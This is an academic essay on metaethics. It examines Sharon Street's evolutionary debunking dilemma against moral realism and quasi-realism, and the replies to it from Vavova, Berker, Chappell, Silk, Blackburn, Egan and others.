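Street's more general answer is that third-factor explanations are "trivially question-begging". She asked why we should expect our values to match the independent truth, and the realist answered by assuming that one of them does. We would have come to think pain is bad whether or not it was. If we had evolved like lions, our philosophers could have assumed that killing another male's young is good and concluded that natural selection had led them to see this. Street also asks how the realist knows that pain makes things bad. He will have to rely on further evaluative judgements, which also have an evolutionary history.

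Street accepts that we can't show our senses to be reliable without using them, but she thinks some ways of using them are better than others. Someone might argue that his eyesight is good because there are six chairs in the room and he sees six, but he would have learned nothing about his eyesight. Someone else might explain that animals which couldn't detect nearby objects tended to collide with them or get eaten by them. This explanation also relies on the senses, but it gives a reason to expect them to be accurate. Street thinks third-factor explanations are like the argument about the chairs.

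The comparison is a little unfair to Skarsaune, who explains how a great many judgements could be true if pain is bad, though he doesn't explain that starting assumption. He tries to avoid depending on it by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, natural selection has led us towards the truth on a wide range of questions. If not, many of our judgements are false, including the judgement that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, and it is no fault of realism to imply this. This shows that realism doesn't lead to scepticism by itself. But Street can still ask why we should be confident that pain is bad, when we would think so whether or not it was.

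In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova describes the debate as now stuck on which moral beliefs a realist may use in replying to Street. Third-factor theorists think it almost trivially true that pain is bad. To Street's side, they sound like a patient whose optometrist tells him that his colour vision may be faulty. He points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his vision must be fine. Vavova doesn't settle which side is right, but argues that the evolutionary argument fails either way.

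If we may assume that pain is bad, we can use what we know to correct our other moral beliefs. Without any moral assumptions, we have no grounds for thinking that evolution misled us. Natural selection favoured useful beliefs, which is a problem only if the useful moral beliefs differ from the true ones. We think they differ because of moral convictions we already hold. For example, we think racism is wrong even if suspicion of people who looked different helped our ancestors to survive. Someone with no idea what morality requires couldn't say whether it differs from what helped our ancestors.

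One might object that we can recognise a random method without knowing the right answer. Suppose someone tries to identify the nineteenth American president by drawing a name from a hat that contains the names of all forty-five. We can say that he will probably be wrong without knowing who the nineteenth president was. Vavova replies that we do know something relevant, namely that the hat has no connection with who became president. To say the same about evolution and morality, we would need to know something about morality.

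Vavova's earlier paper, *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, distinguishes two principles that Street might be using. On the first, we should give up a belief if we have good reason to think it mistaken. On the second, we should give it up if we have no independent reason to think it true. The second would require us to give up our moral beliefs, but also everything we learn through our senses, because we can't check all our senses at once without relying on at least one of them. Since that conclusion wouldn't depend on evolution, Vavova thinks that Street should rely on the first principle, which requires evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken.

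In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke replies on Street's behalf that Street doesn't have to claim that true moral beliefs differ from useful ones. Realists already think they do, and Street can argue that their view undermines itself. But if a realist can use her belief that racism is wrong to identify evolved values that are mistaken, she can also use her belief that pain is bad to identify ones that aren't. She would then conclude that some of our evolved values are mistaken, which most realists think anyway.

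Vavova claims to show only that the evolutionary story gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, not that they are true. A realist could accept this argument and keep her moral beliefs, but unless she is satisfied with a third-factor explanation, she would still have no explanation of why those beliefs match the mind-independent truths.

### Whether Street's own view is exposed

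Berker thinks Street has run two arguments together. One is about evolution, and he thinks realists can answer it piecemeal, by conceding that natural selection caused some false judgements, offering third-factor explanations of others, and treating still others as by-products of a general ability to reason. The other is that realists must show their moral judgements to be reliable without relying on any of them. Berker considers this one of the hardest problems in philosophy, because it arises for all our most basic ways of forming beliefs. Evolution adds little to it. A creature that popped into existence five minutes ago would have the same problem, since something must have caused its values. Street herself says, at the end of her 2006 paper, that other causes could have the same role as natural selection if they influenced our values extensively enough.

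If this is right, evolution does little to show that value depends on our minds, unless antirealists can solve the problem and realists can't. Street thinks antirealists can solve it, because they hold that truths about value depend on attitudes that natural selection helped to shape.

Berker tests this against Humean constructivism. On this view, if Ann judges that she must be in Rome, and nothing she values more deeply conflicts with this, her judgement makes itself true. But her judgements about Ben's reasons don't make themselves true, because his reasons depend on what he values, so their accuracy needs a different explanation. Berker argues that a shared evolutionary past, which might give Ann and Ben similar values, isn't enough to explain it, because people disagree too much and because it wouldn't explain Ann's accuracy about anyone whose evolutionary past was different.

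Ann could find out what Ben values and apply the principle that people's reasons follow from their own values. This is a better answer, but a realist could similarly find out what hurts Ben and apply the principle that pain is bad. Both use a principle to get from ordinary facts to reasons, and both must explain how they know that principle. If the realist's principle begs the question, it is hard to see why the constructivist's doesn't.

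Street replies that constructivists don't need first-order claims to support their principle, because an alien with quite different values could arrive at it through the same arguments. Berker disagrees, partly because the last step of the Rome argument is doubtful. He also objects that Street says the deeper value prevails when values conflict, but doesn't say how to combine strength with centrality when measuring depth. Two people could combine them differently while both understanding what a reason is. Their disagreement would be about what someone has reason to do, which is a first-order question, and natural selection may have influenced their answers.

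Berker's argument is persuasive, though it puts realists and constructivists in the same position and doesn't show that realists are right. They still differ in how much error they allow. If Humean constructivism is true and Ann's values are mostly consistent, she can't be wrong about most of her own reasons, however she came by her values. Realists have to admit that everyone might be badly wrong. That may make constructivism more comforting, but it isn't evidence that constructivism is true. As Skarsaune points out, some people are realists partly because they think antirealism makes serious error too unlikely.

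## Street's argument that quasi-realists inherit the dilemma

Quasi-realists also leave room for serious error, since they say that we could all approve of cruelty and be wrong. Street set them aside in 2006 but returned to them five years later in "Mind-Independence Without the Mystery".

Street argues that once quasi-realists have earned the right to call moral truth independent of us, they have good reason not to. For the sake of argument, she grants Blackburn and Gibbard their expressivist reading of mind-independence. She says they have a "split personality", because they call value independent of our attitudes when they moralise and explain moral judgements as expressions of attitude when they theorise, but she doesn't accuse them of contradicting themselves. She also doesn't raise either of the two usual objections to quasi-realism. Some critics had doubted that expressivists could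 explain what moral words mean after "if", and others had suspected that an expressivist who managed to explain everything would turn out to be a realist.

### An objection in the quasi-realist's own terms

Gibbard gives his own version of the internal reading in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), which treats normative judgements as plans. Roughly, someone who thinks it wrong to kick dogs for fun plans not to do it. If she adds that its wrongness is a fact independent of us, she plans not to do it even if she comes to approve of it. This is an ordinary kind of plan, like that of a man who gives a friend his car keys before a party because he expects to want something else later.

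Street then treats the objections to mind-independence the same way. Suppose a man learns that someone chose his convictions about how to treat his neighbours by drawing cards. He would probably decide not to rely on them. The advice not to trust convictions acquired that way is about how to think and live, so Gibbard can read it as expressing a plan and Blackburn can read it as expressing a low opinion of a sensibility. Street thinks that if value is independent of us, natural selection had about as little to do with it as the cards had to do with how the man should treat his neighbours. A quasi-realist can understand this worry in his own terms, so he has to say whether he shares it.

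Street makes the same argument against Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher and a realist. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a series of blog posts on her article of that name, explains that Dworkin denied that anyone can judge ethics from outside. In his view, a person who says that everything is relative is making a moral claim, perhaps a plea for tolerance, and so is a person who says that torture would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it. This is close to Blackburn's position. Street grants Dworkin's view and asks what reason there is to believe the claim about torture, given where our moral beliefs came from.

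Her argument against quasi-realists runs roughly as follows.

1. What is valuable, and what we have reason to do, does not depend on our evaluative attitudes. (The quasi-realist asserts this on the internal reading.)
2. Natural selection and other causes had a great influence on our evaluative attitudes.
3. Either those causes tended to lead us towards the independent truths about value, or they did not.
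4. The claim that they did is poor science, because we can explain our evaluative attitudes better by how they made our ancestors behave.
5. If they did not, we are in all likelihood hopeless at recognising the independent truths.
6. We are not hopeless at recognising what is valuable or what we have reason to do.
7. The quasi-realist should therefore give up the first premise.

Premises 2 to 4 restate the 2006 dilemma, and the fourth has the same gap that third-factor theorists exploit. Apart from that gap, quasi-realists have a harder time than realists resisting these premises. Parfit could hope that biologists had overlooked our ability to respond to reasons, but quasi-realists became expressivists largely because they wanted an account of moral thought that fits with science and has no special faculty for detecting moral facts. They already explain moral judgement by what it does for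 creatures who have to live together.

Quasi-realists will also be sympathetic to the main support for the fifth premise. *Applications in Metaethics* quotes Street as saying that, as far as our concepts go, the independent truth about value "could be anything". Expressivists agree, because on their view someone who thinks the best life is spent counting blades of grass is expressing a strange attitude and needn't be misusing the word "best". Street then asks how likely it is that causes that were "as good as random with respect to the normative truth" led us to the right values. Some critics object that "truth" has a thicker sense in this question than in the claim she began by granting.

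A quasi-realist who makes all the realist's claims says that value is independent of us and that we are fairly good at recognising it. He must then explain why we are fairly good at recognising it, which Street thinks realists can't do. He could avoid having to explain this by refusing to speak of moral truth at all, as old-fashioned expressivists did, since there would then be nothing for our attitudes to match. But he would be abandoning the quasi-realist project. Or he could keep moral truth and give up its independence, as Street recommends.

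On the internal reading, a quasi-realist who took Street's advice would be changing their moral outlook. They would have to stop disapproving of sensibilities on which people's own values determine what they have reason to do. Humean constructivism is less crude than the prison guard's principle, because a guard's enthusiasm for beatings may conflict with things he values more deeply. But if his deeper values are also cruel, the quasi-realist would have to admit that he has reason to continue the beatings.

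Someone might find this harder to believe than anything in premises 2 to 6. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Street recognises that the dilemma alone doesn't establish antirealism, and that she must also show that it outweighs antirealism's odd implications about coherent torturers such as her imaginary Caligula. The handout points out that an alien could follow her whole argument and remain a realist if it was surer that such a torturer has no good reason to torture than of any other normative claim. A quasi-realist can be in the same position. He has to give up something he accepts, but the argument doesn't show that it must be the first premise.

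### Why Street will not settle for scepticism

Street could have stopped at the fifth premise and concluded that we know next to nothing about value. She goes on because nobody can accept this conclusion while deciding what to do. She distinguishes the theoretical standpoint, from which we study ourselves as animals with a history, from the practical standpoint, which we can't avoid because we occupy it whenever we value things and make choices. Her 2006 argument starts from the theoretical standpoint.

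Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move back to her home town to look after her sick father. She weighs his illness against her job and her friends. If she thought she was hopeless at telling what counts in favour of what, she would have no basis for giving his illness more weight than the number of letters in the town's name. Tossing a coin wouldn't help, because she would have to think there was some reason to toss it and do as it said. Staying where she is would also be a choice. In a philosophy seminar she might call herself hopeless at recognising reasons, but she has to stop believing it, or at least ignore it, when she decides about her father.

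One could object that a belief may be true even if nobody can act on it. A climber halfway up a cliff may be unable to go on if he thinks his rope is frayed, but that has no bearing on the state of the rope. This is a strong objection from a realist, who thinks the truth about value is as independent of our practical needs as the state of the rope is of the climber's. It sounds odder from a quasi-realist. He thinks that premises 1 and 6 both express attitudes, so for him the choice of which to give up is a question about how to live, and it seems relevant that nobody could live with one of the answers. He also set out to vindicate ordinary moral practice, and he would undermine it if he concluded that people who argue about right and wrong are nearly always mistaken.

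But this only supports premise 6. A person can go on deliberating just as well by keeping premises 1 and 6 and denying premise 5, which says that a history unrelated to moral truth makes us likely to be wrong about it. Street's best-known objection is that denying premise 5 is like claiming to have won a lottery.

### The lottery ticket

Dworkin originally compared holding true moral beliefs to winning a lottery. A woman who hears that her numbers have come up shouldn't doubt it just because the odds were against her, and she doesn't need a deep explanation of why she won. Dworkin thought we could say the same about our moral beliefs, which simply happen to be true. Street answers, as *Objectivity and Truth* reports, that it would be insane to believe before the draw that you had won, and in the moral case nobody has announced any numbers. The realist believes that only one of the countless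 coherent systems of values, or perhaps a few, is correct, and that different causes might have led us to endorse any of the others. If asked why she thinks ours is correct, she can only repeat that it is.

Dworkin could say that our moral beliefs give us reasons for one another. For example, we think we should keep promises partly because we think trust is valuable. But any coherent system has this kind of support, including that of someone who lives to count grass, so it gives us no reason to prefer ours. Street wants only some reason, other than the beliefs themselves, to think our beliefs match the independent truth. She doesn't require that moral facts cause our beliefs. She also insists that she isn't demanding a justification from outside ethics, since she has accepted that mind-independence is a claim within it.

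Numbers make it easier to see what the comparison assumes. Suppose there are 1,000 coherent value systems and exactly one of them is correct. History led us to ours, and it would have been just as likely to do so whichever system was correct. By Bayes' theorem,

P(ours is correct, given our history) = P(ours is correct) × P(our history, if ours is correct) ÷ P(our history)

Since our history is unrelated to the truth, the last two probabilities are equal and cancel out. Learning about that history therefore doesn't change our starting probability. If we began by giving all 1,000 systems equal odds, the chance that ours is correct is still 1 in 1,000, like that of a single ticket in a lottery. If we began by giving ours a probability of 0.9, it stays at 0.9.

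If our evolutionary history had been a hundred times as likely to lead us to the correct system as to any other, the 1 in 1,000 would have risen to about 9 per cent and the 0.9 to about 99.9 per cent. So evolution matters because it doesn't provide this boost. But the first person ends up a sceptic because she gave every system equal odds to start with.

### Whether the odds should be equal

In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) sees no reason to start by treating every conceivable moral truth as equally likely. We give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, and it is irrational not to match our confidence to chances we know. No such draw determined the moral truth. Chappell thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and finds nothing in Street's argument to change his mind. Street is right that our concepts allow the independent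 truth to be anything, but some of the possibilities they allow can still be very unlikely.

The 1 in 1,000 figure also depends on how we count. Someone who divides value systems into those that treat pain as good, bad or neither, and gives each group equal odds, gets 1 in 3 for the view that pain is bad. If she then splits each group into finer systems and gives those equal odds, the result depends on how many systems are in each group. Nothing about the moral truth determines which way of counting is right.

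Chappell compares us to an alien species. If we know only that the aliens have some values, we have no reason to expect those values to be right. If we then learn that they are sympathetic and help other creatures to flourish, we can be fairly confident that their values are roughly right, however they acquired them. If we learn instead that they enjoy torture, we will conclude that their values are not. He thinks we may judge our own values in the same way.

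Street and Chappell each find their own figure obvious because they start from different information. Street reasons as if we had yet to find out which values history gave us, while Chappell reasons from the values we have. Suppose history picks one of 1,000 value systems at random for a woman's people, and she is 90 per cent sure that a particular system, which condemns cruelty, is the correct one. Before she learns which system her people were given, she should put the chance that theirs is correct at only 1 in 1,000. Once she learns that theirs is the one that condemns cruelty, she should put the chance at 90 per cent.

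Street can reply that we aren't entitled to look, because our 0.9 confidence is itself a product of our history. If there were 1,000 peoples, one for each system, and each was 90 per cent sure that its own system was correct, at least 999 of them would be wrong. Chappell accepts that our confidence looks just like that of people who think pain is good. He says that their view is wrong in substance, and that the correct view would have the same structure. That is true, but people who think pain is good could say the same.

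Luck doesn't always undermine a belief. Chappell first made his objection in a blog post, *The Moral Lottery* (2011), where he gives the example of someone who was nearly brought up in a cult that expects the future to be unlike the past. She is lucky to reason as well as she does, but that doesn't mean she needs to distrust her reasoning. Chappell agrees that realists must think themselves lucky, but he distinguishes being lucky to have a reliable mind from having an unreliable mind that happens to be right on some occasion. He thinks only the second should worry us.

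He also sketches how moral knowledge might work. Some people have a psychology that fits the moral facts, for instance because they take it for granted that pain is bad, and they are justified in what they conclude from it. One reader of the post complained that this amounts to little more than the claim that certain minds have some property and that people with those minds make justified moral judgements. The sketch shows how a realist could know moral truths without first proving that she is reliable, but it gives her no reason to think she has the right sort of mind.

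Street's most careful reply returns to her contrast between counting the chairs and explaining why animals came to detect objects. Chappell reads her as allowing accounts of our reliability that draw on the general nature of a subject, but not ones that assume particular claims within it. Physical objects by their nature affect animals, and on Humean constructivism reasons by their nature follow from what we value. Non-natural moral truths affect nothing, so a realist can start only from particular moral claims.

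Chappell rejects the restriction, saying that we may use everything we find plausible, including particular moral convictions, when we work out what to believe. He quotes Parfit, who imagines a despot demanding that people prove a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. They would fail, but that wouldn't show that the clock was wrong. Street might answer that we have no more reason to trust a clock set by guesswork than to trust that a name drawn from a hat is the president's.

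The handout *Applications in Metaethics* questions whether the explanations Street prefers are any better. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about a lost period of history, and it includes an account of how people checked such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. According to the handout, this account gives us no reason to trust the book. By the same reasoning, Street's evolutionary account of our senses gives us no reason to trust them. If so, Street's preferred explanations show only that our beliefs about the physical world fit together, and a realist's moral beliefs can fit together too.

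Chappell also tries a quicker argument. If Street says that realists ought to give the systems equal odds even if their own beliefs don't commit them to it, she is asserting a mind-independent truth about what to believe, and she doesn't think there are any. Chappell's argument is too quick, because Street says that she is appealing to norms we already accept. Most people do accept that a striking coincidence calls for an explanation, but they may not accept that they should give up their most confident beliefs whenever they can't provide one.

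Chappell, then, has the stronger argument about the odds. Nothing Street says about evolution requires treating moral systems like lottery tickets. But her challenge doesn't depend on that comparison. In *Objectivity and Truth*, she calls the match between our values and the independent truth puzzling, while allowing that for all we know it may be highly probable. A person who is 90 per cent sure that her values are correct can still wonder how she came to have correct ones.

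A quasi-realist can use Chappell's objection too, and in one way it suits him better than it suits a realist, because for an expressivist, someone who gave equal odds to all 1,000 systems would be no more against cruelty than against mercy. Hardly anyone is in that state, and on Street's own account of the practical standpoint, nobody in it could make a decision. But the quasi-realist would also have to accept Chappell's admission that we are lucky to have the values we have. That is one of the realist's difficulties that quasi-realists had hoped to avoid while still calling moral truth independent.

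### Whether expressivism is idle

Near the end of the 2011 paper, Street asks what expressivism has achieved if people can go on debating mind-independence as before. She thinks that debate is the one that matters, and that an expressivist reading of its terms doesn't advance it. If her dilemma succeeds, value depends on our attitudes, and philosophers who accept this have simpler theories to choose from.

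Her example is David Lewis's theory, on which a thing is valuable if we would desire to desire it once we had fully imagined what it is like. Solitude would be valuable, for example, if people who had fully imagined a solitary life would want to want it. On this theory, "solitude is valuable" describes something, so its meaning in an "if" clause is no more puzzling than the meaning of "solitude is rare" in one. Street suggests that the theory answers all the questions expressivists wanted to answer and avoids the Frege–Geach problem.

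The philosopher Alex Silk has defended expressivists against this charge. He points out that Lewis's theory, as Street uses it, is about what value is, while expressivism is about what sentences mean. For the two to compete, Street has to add the claim about meaning that sentences about value express ordinary propositions. We can think of an ordinary proposition as dividing possible worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. On the kind of expressivism Silk has in mind, a sentence about value instead divides combinations of a possible world and a set of standards.

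Suppose Ann and Ben agree about everything that people would want to want after imagining solitude, but Ann calls solitude valuable and Ben does not. If sentences about value express ordinary propositions and Lewis is right about what value is, at least one of them has misunderstood something or drawn the wrong conclusion from the facts. On the expressivist account, they may agree completely about the world and differ in their standards. Deciding between these accounts would require looking at how people use and understand words like "valuable". Street's argument about evolution doesn't bear on that, and she offers no other argument that does.

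Silk also finds the comparison unfair. Lewis's theory and a claim about meaning together answer two questions. Street compares this combination with expressivism alone, which answers only one, and objects that expressivism leaves the other open. Silk thinks she should have compared it with quasi-realism, which combines expressivism with a view about mind-independence. In Silk's view, an answer to one question isn't flawed because it leaves others unanswered.

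Silk is right about this, but his defence protects less than Blackburn and Gibbard wanted. It would let an expressivist accept everything Street says about evolution, agree that value depends on our attitudes, and still explain moral language as before. But Blackburn and Gibbard also recommended expressivism as a way to keep the realist's convictions about cruelty without having to explain how we detect moral facts. If Street is right, an expressivist theory of meaning can't do that by itself, and they need a separate explanation of how we came to have the right attitudes.

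## Blackburn's reply that debunking worries are moral claims

Blackburn doesn't think he owes Street the kind of explanation she wants. On 28 October 2009 he posted a reply, "Sharon Street on the Independent Normative Truth as Such", on his Cambridge website. He was answering a draft of her paper, which came out two years later. Golub's *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge* (2017) cites the reply as an unpublished manuscript and groups it with a response that Gibbard published in 2011. On Golub's reading, both men treat questions about truth and objectivity as questions within ethics, and then defend our beliefs with first-order arguments. If we doubt our ability to recognise reasons, we can think of the verdicts we are surest of, for example that nobody can have a reason to torture children for fun.

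This alone would hardly trouble Street, who is as confident as most people that torturing children is wrong. Blackburn's case for this reply depends on what it means to say that evolution misled us.

### What it would mean for evolution to have misled us

Suppose a woman says that evolution led us astray about strangers. On the internal reading, she means that natural selection gave us a tendency to care less about strangers and that this tendency is bad. She is criticising an attitude, and she can't justify the criticism just by saying where the attitude came from, because natural selection also made us love our children, and hardly anyone thinks worse of parental love for that reason. She will have to give a moral reason, such as that strangers suffer as much as our relatives do.

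The evolutionary history can still help her. People sometimes defend favouritism by saying that such a widespread feeling must contain some wisdom. She can reply that evolution would have made it just as widespread if it contained none. This removes one defence of favouritism, but its fault is still that it ignores people who suffer.

Blackburn accepts criticism of this kind, which succeeds or fails one attitude at a time, but he denies that anyone can extend it to all our attitudes at once. To condemn favouritism, the woman relies on her concern about suffering. If she tried to condemn all her evaluative attitudes together, she would have none left to rely on. A person who lost all her evaluative attitudes wouldn't conclude that they had been bad, because she would no longer think anything good or bad.

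Sinclair and Chamberlain distinguish sceptical debunking arguments, which conclude that some of our beliefs are unjustified or fall short of knowledge, from conditional ones, which conclude that we should reject a theory because it would lead to scepticism. Street's argument is conditional, since she rejects mind-independence and not our values. To answer her, Blackburn therefore has to do more than defend our attitudes. He has to reject her step from "natural selection had nothing to do with the independent truths about value" to "we are probably hopeless at recognising them". He argues that "hopeless" is a moral verdict on our attitudes, and that our evolutionary history gives us no moral reason to reach it.

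### Repairing the boat at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea, who can replace any plank but must stand on others while they do it. Blackburn applied the image to his own moral opinions in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He sees that ignorance, insensitivity and immaturity give other people bad opinions, and he thinks it would be smug to assume he is exempt. To find out whether he has such faults, he relies on some of his opinions while he examines others.

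Blackburn calls Street's conclusion that our moral beliefs as a whole are probably unsound Cartesian realism. Descartes tried to doubt nearly everything at once by imagining that a demon deceived him. A Cartesian realist about ethics thinks moral truth is so separate from moral thinking that even our most careful thinking might miss it entirely. This realist notices that any of her moral beliefs might be false and infers that they might all be false. That doesn't follow, because a claim that might be true of any member of a group can't always be true of all of them. For example, any pupil in a class might have scored below the class average, but they can't all have done so.

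Suppose a woman has 100 moral beliefs and is 95 per cent sure of each. If her mistakes are independent, she should expect about five beliefs to be false. The chance that all 100 are true is only about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100), so she can be almost certain she is wrong about something. But the chance that she is wrong about more than half of them is too small to worry about, so ordinary modesty about each belief gives her no reason to fear that she is wrong about nearly everything.

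The result changes if her mistakes are not independent. Suppose all 100 beliefs come from one source, which is either sound or worthless. She can still be 95 per cent sure of each belief, but she now has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about all of them. Street traces a great many of our values to the same causes, which gives a reason to take this possibility seriously without relying on the Cartesian realist's bad inference.

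Street can cast doubt on all our values without examining each one or setting aside everything else we believe. She starts from things we already accept, including biology and the view that one shouldn't trust convictions picked by drawing cards. Blackburn can answer that learning the origin of our values gives us reason to doubt them only if we already know that this kind of origin tends to produce error, and that, as Vavova argues, we can't know this without relying on some of our values. This is a better defence than the charge of Cartesian realism, because it doesn't depend on calling large-scale error impossible.

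People sometimes discover that they were wrong about morality on a large scale. A woman who grew up in a violent sect may come to think, forty years later, that nearly everything it taught her about right and wrong was false. She relied on some of her beliefs to revise others, perhaps starting with a suspicion that the leaders were lying, until few of the original ones were left. A quasi-realist can easily understand her judgment that her younger self had bad attitudes. So he should also understand her if she wonders whether she is in a similar position now. At most he can say that she couldn't discover this about her whole present outlook all at once.

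### Doubting a method without finding a mistake

People can also doubt a set of judgements without criticising any of them. Suppose a teacher marks a pile of literature essays one evening and learns the next day that her cough medicine makes people's judgement erratic. She has no reason to think that any particular mark is too high or too low, but she should still mark the essays again, and her reason has nothing to do with literature. Someone who doubts our moral beliefs because of their history may likewise be raising an epistemic doubt, about whether we are reliable enough for those beliefs to be justified. Blackburn therefore seems wrong to insist that such a doubt needs moral grounds.

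The question of grounds also affects what Blackburn may say in reply. Sinclair and Chamberlain note that some debunkers argue that our moral beliefs are off track, and so must assume something about what the moral truth is. It then seems fair for their opponents to make moral assumptions too. Other debunkers argue only that our evidence for moral beliefs is weaker than we thought, as the teacher's impressions of the essays were. It is less clear that moral claims can answer these debunkers, just as the teacher couldn't defend her marks by pointing out that essay twelve was very good.

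A quasi-realist could reply that "reliable" and "justified" also express attitudes. On this view, calling a method of forming beliefs unreliable expresses disapproval of relying on it. But the teacher disapproves of the work she did that evening because of a fact about cough medicine, and that fact is the same whether or not "unreliable" expresses an attitude. Even if debunking worries are normative, some may be epistemic rather than moral.

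Blackburn has a better reply. The cough medicine cast doubt on the marks because it weakened their connection to the quality of the essays. A man who got his convictions about his neighbours from a pack of cards has the same problem, since the cards had no connection to the neighbours. But our disapproval of cruelty responds to the victim's pain, and it weakens when we learn that a supposed victim was only acting. Anyone who thinks that a moral sensibility should respond to pain will judge that ours works well, whatever its origin.

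Blackburn's reply addresses the suggestion that our moral judgements are erratic. It relies on the first-order claim that pain is the right thing to respond to, so the debunker can ask how we came to have a sensibility that responds to the right thing. She is no longer asking whether our moral judgements are justified, and may grant both that they are and that pain is bad.

### The same answer from people we think are wrong

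Imagine a clan whose members believe that an insult to one of them calls for revenge on the offender's family for seven generations. An anthropologist tells them that this belief arose because clans with a reputation for vengeance suffered fewer raids. To decide whether this history discredits the belief, the elders check it against their other values, mainly loyalty, courage and respect for the dead, all of which support it. They conclude that evolution and custom have served them well.

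The elders have followed Blackburn's procedure. They treated the doubt as a moral criticism, looked for moral grounds to support it and found none. Street's Caligula, or anyone else with coherent values, could do the same.

Blackburn would say that the elders are wrong because they give no weight to what happens to the offender's innocent great-grandchildren. He is criticising their values, not their procedure, as Chappell does with people who think pain is good. He can add that no procedure could protect people from error whatever values they started with, and that nobody expects this in other subjects. Someone who starts with enough false beliefs about medicine can reason carefully and still poison himself.

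All of that seems right, but it limits what the procedure can do for us. We will give up an attitude in response to a debunking story only when our other values already count against it. We give up favouring our own group because we also care about suffering in general, while the elders have no comparable value that counts against revenge. If we have a bias that fits all our other values, we will pass, as the elders did. Passing is therefore no evidence either way about whether we have such a bias.

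### A reason for each belief

Suppose a student gets 95 out of 100 questions right in a chemistry exam, and her teacher wonders how she did so well. A colleague goes through the 95 answers and explains why each is correct. Copper sulphate solution, for example, is blue because of how its ions absorb light. The teacher now knows why the answers are correct, but he still doesn't know whether she studied hard, guessed well or saw the questions in advance.

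Critics say that Blackburn's defence of our moral beliefs leaves a similar gap. Sinclair and Chamberlain imagine someone who explains that murder is wrong because it ends lives, that random violence is wrong because it causes pain and suffering, and so on. Each explanation may be good, but together they don't tell us why our ways of forming moral beliefs should produce so many true ones. Dreier made the point in 2012 with beliefs about how hot things are. We explain why most of these are accurate by saying that people can feel temperature and that animals with poor detectors fared worse, not by offering "a catalogue of the beliefs we have plus an explanation, piecemeal". Sinclair and Chamberlain say that Blackburn's reply to Street may make the mistake of offering such a list, and they don't want to dispute Dreier and Golub's view that it does.

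In Golub's version of the challenge, we assume that our normative beliefs are mostly true and have to explain how they came to be so. Reassuring people that the beliefs are true only repeats that assumption. This is also why begging the question, the charge Street brings against third-factor theorists, isn't the main problem here. Blackburn can assume that cruelty is wrong, but he needs to use that assumption to explain how our beliefs came to be mostly true.

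Minimalism about truth doesn't help Blackburn. Minimalists hold that calling a belief true adds nothing to the belief, which might seem to leave no relation between our beliefs and the truth to explain. But they usually apply this view to every subject. Golub points out that if minimalism removed the demand for an explanation in ethics, it would also remove it for beliefs about shapes and temperatures, where the demand makes sense and we can meet it.

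Another possible reply appeals to the practical nature of moral judgement. Gibbard thinks we needn't worry about lacking the kind of vindication we have for beliefs about the natural world, because normative judgements are plans, and nobody can plan coherently without trusting their ability to plan correctly. Street says much the same about the practical standpoint. But a pilot in fog also has to trust her instruments, and it still makes sense to ask why they are accurate. Golub similarly replies that moral beliefs can motivate us without this bearing on why so many of them are true.

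This objection is harder for Blackburn to answer than the previous two, partly because those who raise it accept so much of what he says. It also removes an advantage he seemed to have over realists. As Golub notes, a realist with no sympathy for expressivism can defend our beliefs with moral arguments just as well, and Dworkin did. If that defence were enough, Street's dilemma would not threaten realists, and nobody would need quasi-realism to avoid it. Quasi-realists have since looked for more general explanations of our reliability, and how much they need to explain depends on how wrong they think they could be.

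### Egan's charge that quasi-realists cannot doubt themselves

Andy Egan pointed out a consequence of Blackburn's account of self-doubt in 2007. When Blackburn wonders whether one of his moral opinions is mistaken, he wonders whether he would give it up if he were better informed, more sensitive or more imaginative. Sinclair and Chamberlain explain this kind of improvement in terms of attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes. A man may disapprove of relying on hearsay and then notice that his attitude to murder rests entirely on hearsay. He improves his set of attitudes by dropping that one, and improves it further by forming a new one in response to what murder is like. On this account, someone who fears that an opinion is mistaken fears that it wouldn't survive this kind of improvement.

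Egan asks about stable moral beliefs, which their holder would keep through every change that she would count as an improvement. Suppose Ann has a stable belief that eating meat is wrong. If doubting it can only mean suspecting that it wouldn't survive improvement, its stability leaves her nothing to suspect. She can therefore say in advance that any of her moral beliefs is true if it is stable.

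Ann can't say this about Ben, who believes just as stably that eating meat is fine. She thinks he is wrong, even though no improvement he would recognise could change his mind. So she has to hold that other people can be wrong in a way that she can't. Egan calls this kind of mistake fundamental moral error. If Ben is a quasi-realist, he has to make the same exception for himself.

Ann could treat everyone alike by saying that Ben's stable beliefs are true too, but then eating meat would be both wrong and fine. To avoid the contradiction, she would have to say that it is wrong for her and fine for him, which is the relativism that Blackburn regards as dodging the issue. She would also have to stop calling Caligula mistaken if his values are stable.

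The charge leaves room for a good deal of ordinary humility. Ann hasn't read everything or met everyone who might change her mind, so she doesn't know which of her beliefs are stable and can suspect any particular one, including her belief about meat. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats Egan's complaint as a charge of smugness, and argues that it becomes less worrying once we consider what is bad about being smug and what the opposite virtue is for. This helps, because people usually call someone smug for how she behaves in a disagreement, for example if she doesn't listen or assumes that her critics are stupid. But Ann could avoid both faults and still be committed to thinking that her stable beliefs are guaranteed to be true and Ben's are not. It is hard to see what could justify this, since she has no evidence that she differs from Ben in any relevant way.

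### Blackburn's answer to Egan

Blackburn replied in "Truth and A Priori Possibility", published in 2009, the year he posted his reply to Street. According to Sinclair and Chamberlain, his main idea is that because the quasi-realist is a minimalist about truth and error, he needn't offer a theory of what moral error is or when it occurs. The quasi-realist explains why people have a practice of calling moral opinions mistaken, and leaves it to moral argument to settle which ones are.

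Egan's conclusion requires the claim that surviving improvement is what it takes for one's belief to be right, not just a description of how people worry about being wrong. Suppose a historian thinks that Mary Shelley wrote a certain letter. When she worries that she is wrong, she worries that an archive somewhere holds evidence against her. But she doesn't think that being wrong consists in the existence of such evidence. If someone else wrote the letter and a fire destroyed the only proof, her belief would survive every investigation and still be false.

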